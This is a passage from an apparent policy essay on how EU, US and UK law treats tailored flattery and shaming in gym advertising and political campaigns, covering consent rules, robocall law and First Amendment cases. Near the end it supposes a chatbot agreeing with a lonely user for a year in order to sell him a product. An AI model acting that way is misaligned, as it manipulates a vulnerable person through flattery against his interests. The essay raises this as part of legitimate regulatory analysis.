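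The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds, also enforces codes that require advertisements to be socially responsible. In 2015 it received 378 complaints about a poster that showed a woman in a bikini with the words "Are you beach body ready?", and decided that the poster was neither offensive nor irresponsible. In 2018 it banned a television advertisement for breast surgery after finding that it exploited young women's insecurities about their bodies. The photo message is more personal than the poster, but it is for exercise rather than surgery, so it is hard to predict how the authority would rule.

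The codes don't cover advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters, so the authority could act against the gym but not against a British version of the Odell campaign.

Applied to the gym's two messages, the commercial rules seem to give these results:

| Law | Last year's photos | Praise for discipline |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | Possibly aggressive, especially if repeated or aimed at people who are ill | Lawful unless the deadline is false |
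| EU AI Act | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Lawful |
| EU Digital Services Act | Banned on platforms if targeting uses health data or profiles known minors | Same as for the photo message |
| US federal consumer law | Probably lawful | Lawful unless the deadline is false |
| UK law and advertising codes | Possibly aggressive or irresponsible | Lawful unless the deadline is false |

### The EU's political advertising regulation

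The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, is much stricter about tailoring than the commercial rules. It restricts the data that a campaign can use to decide who sees a message, whether or not the message is manipulative.

Under the EU's political advertising regulation, an online campaign can target people using their personal data only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data and targeting people at least a year below the voting age, as the European Commission notes in its AI Act guidelines. Political opinions are sensitive data, so a campaign can't use them for profiling even with consent.

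Political advertisements must also carry a label and a notice stating who paid, how much, and which election they concern. If the sender targeted the advertisements, it must explain the main criteria and whether it used AI. A voter could learn from such a notice that the campaign chose her because of her age and district, but the campaign wouldn't have to disclose that the text was meant to flatter her.

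The regulation covers messages that campaigns send directly as well as those they pay platforms to show. It makes an exception for parties and other non-profit groups writing to their own members and subscribers, unless they use personal data to choose who gets which message. A party can use the exception to send all its subscribers the same compliment, but not to tailor compliments to each subscriber's personal data.

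If Odell were running in an EU country, the campaign couldn't buy records of who voted and use them to send people online messages about an election they missed. It could ask people for their details and for consent to send them political messages based on those details. Probably few voters would agree, and most of those who did would be supporters.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation applied. It objected that the definition of political advertising could cover a huge range of issues, and that Google lacked reliable data about local elections to identify such advertisements. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would do the same from October, and called the requirements unworkable. It also stopped accepting advertisements about social issues.

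These objections are partly reasonable. The regulation covers messages designed to influence voting or legislation, and it is hard to tell whether an advertisement about heat pumps does that while parliament is debating a heating law. But both companies also had a financial reason to leave. Political advertising is a tiny part of their business, and breaking the regulation could cost them up to 6% of annual turnover.

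Their withdrawal prevented political microtargeting through Europe's two largest advertising systems, including by campaigns that would have followed the rules. Candidates can still post on the platforms without paying, which helps those with many followers and those whose posts provoke strong reactions.

### Calls, texts and disclosure in American campaigns

The United States has no comparable federal law. The FTC's rules cover commerce, not campaigning, so the agency would not consider whether Odell's message about the neighbours was unfair. A campaign can buy the voter file, combine it with commercial data and write to each voter separately without asking for consent.

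Most states have laws on AI in political advertising, but they mainly require disclaimers on realistic fake images, video and audio. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the number of ads that don't disclose their use of AI. These laws rarely apply to tailored flattery or shame, which is usually text. A few states require campaign chatbots to identify themselves, but chatbots that do so can still flatter voters.

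The federal rules on automated calls are stricter, even for campaigns. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans calls to mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024, after robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges don't have to accept the agency's interpretation of this law, so a judge could now reject the ruling on AI voices.

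The same law restricts texts less than AI voice calls. It covers texts sent with an automatic dialling system, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited this term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Software that texts people on a voter list generally doesn't do that. Odell's campaign would therefore need consent to have an AI voice call voters' mobile phones and shame them, but could usually text them the same words without it.

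### First Amendment limits

A ban on flattering or shaming campaign messages would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than any other kind. A law that restricts such speech because of its content has to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means available. The First Amendment can protect even lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2016, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, to strike down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates.

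California tested these limits in 2024 with a law against deceptive AI-generated election material. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. A state that can't easily ban a fabricated video of a candidate probably can't ban a campaign from truthfully telling someone that she didn't vote in the last election.

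Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving in court. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on elections, the Supreme Court also upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose who paid for their advertisements. But a disclosure requirement can be too burdensome. California's law, among other problems, required a label on parodies so large that it would have filled the screen of the Harris video.

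Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech, and the government can freely ban misleading advertisements, but *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) could make it difficult to restrict tailoring. Drug companies were buying records of what individual doctors prescribed and using them to adapt their sales pitches. Vermont banned this unless the doctor consented, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Vermont had argued that the tailored pitches worked too well, but the court replied that a state can't suppress speech because it is persuasive. A law that stopped gyms from using customers' data to write compliments would face the same argument, although a general privacy law that applied to everyone might survive.

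Courts uphold some limits on how campaigns deliver their messages. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants tried to overturn the ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court kept the ban but removed an exception for calls collecting government debts, because the exception favoured one kind of speech over another.

American law does little to restrict shaming voters. Before the 2016 Iowa caucuses, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent people a mailer headed "Voting Violation", which graded them and their neighbours on how often they voted. Iowa's secretary of state condemned it for misrepresenting the law, because voting infrequently isn't a violation. His legal objection was to that false claim and the mailer's official appearance. He would have had much less reason to object to an equally unpleasant mailer headed "Your neighbours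 vote more than you do".

### Whether stricter rules are justified

Much of the case for stricter rules is that individuals can't find out how a message was tailored to them. A woman who gets the photo message doesn't know what the gym inferred about her, or that others received something different, so she can hardly prove that it exploited her. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to adjust the burden of proof for consumers and to consider banning personalised advertising altogether.

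Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the EU's new proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The experiments on labels support this, because many people went along with persuasion even when warned about it. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) note in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* that personalised marketing can create new vulnerabilities as well as exploit existing ones. This is a risk when the photo message reaches the wrong people, and a reason to act before the harm is visible.

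Supporters can also cite the Commission's estimate, reported by Domínguez de Olazábal, that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including wasted time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. But the estimate covers the whole package, from subscription traps to video games, and doesn't show how much of the loss comes from tailored advertising.

Opponents, such as the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025), reply that the consumer directive, the GDPR and other European laws already cover manipulative design, including confirm-shaming. The group's members would have to pay to comply with any new rules, but it has a point. The directive could already apply to the worst version of the photo message, and a new law wouldn't help if regulators lack the staff or evidence to enforce it.

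Vague rules are a more serious problem. A gym owner can tell whether a deadline is false, but has no reliable way to tell whether a message "appreciably" impairs readers' judgement. Large companies can ask their lawyers, while small ones may give up useful advertising or ignore the rule. In politics, officials could use a vague ban on manipulative messages against their opponents, because almost every campaign tries to make people feel proud or ashamed of something, sometimes with good reason.

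Strict rules can also harm the people they are meant to help. A new party with 300 supporters and no mailing list needs cheap advertising more than a governing party does. Under the EU regulation, it has to produce notices and keep records, and it can no longer buy political advertisements from Google or Meta. Most experiments found that tailoring adds little to a good generic message, so critics can reasonably ask whether preventing tailoring justified these burdens. The same finding weakens the campaigns' complaint, since they can't lose much persuasive power by sending everyone the same text.

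Restricting the data advertisers may use looks more promising than banning manipulation. Under a rule against using inferred health problems or insecurities to select or write advertisements, businesses would know in advance what they may not do, and investigators could check their records. A gym could still send the same shaming message to its whole mailing list, but most gyms wouldn't want to.

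### Flattery that no law reaches

Such a rule would do little about flattery based on harmless facts, such as how often a gym member trains. A true compliment isn't deceptive, and because it is pleasant, it is hard to describe as pressure. The recipient loses at most the price of something she may enjoy, which is well short of significant harm. Eylon and Heyd would say the gym has given her a false picture of their relationship, but none of these laws treats that as an injury.

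The law has a precedent for the rule suggested earlier for platforms, that data must support any praise based on it. Regulators in the US and Europe already expect advertisers to have evidence for factual claims about their products, and could expect the same for factual claims about the reader. But the gym could still tell her that she was special, because no regulator could test that claim.

Repeated flattery is harder to regulate because its effects may build up even if no single message is objectionable. A chatbot could spend a year agreeing with a lonely user and then recommend a product in a clearly labelled, accurate advertisement. A campaign could do the same to the widower before asking for his vote. In the EU, the campaign would need his consent to use his data this way, but he might well give it because he hears from the campaign more often than from anyone else.
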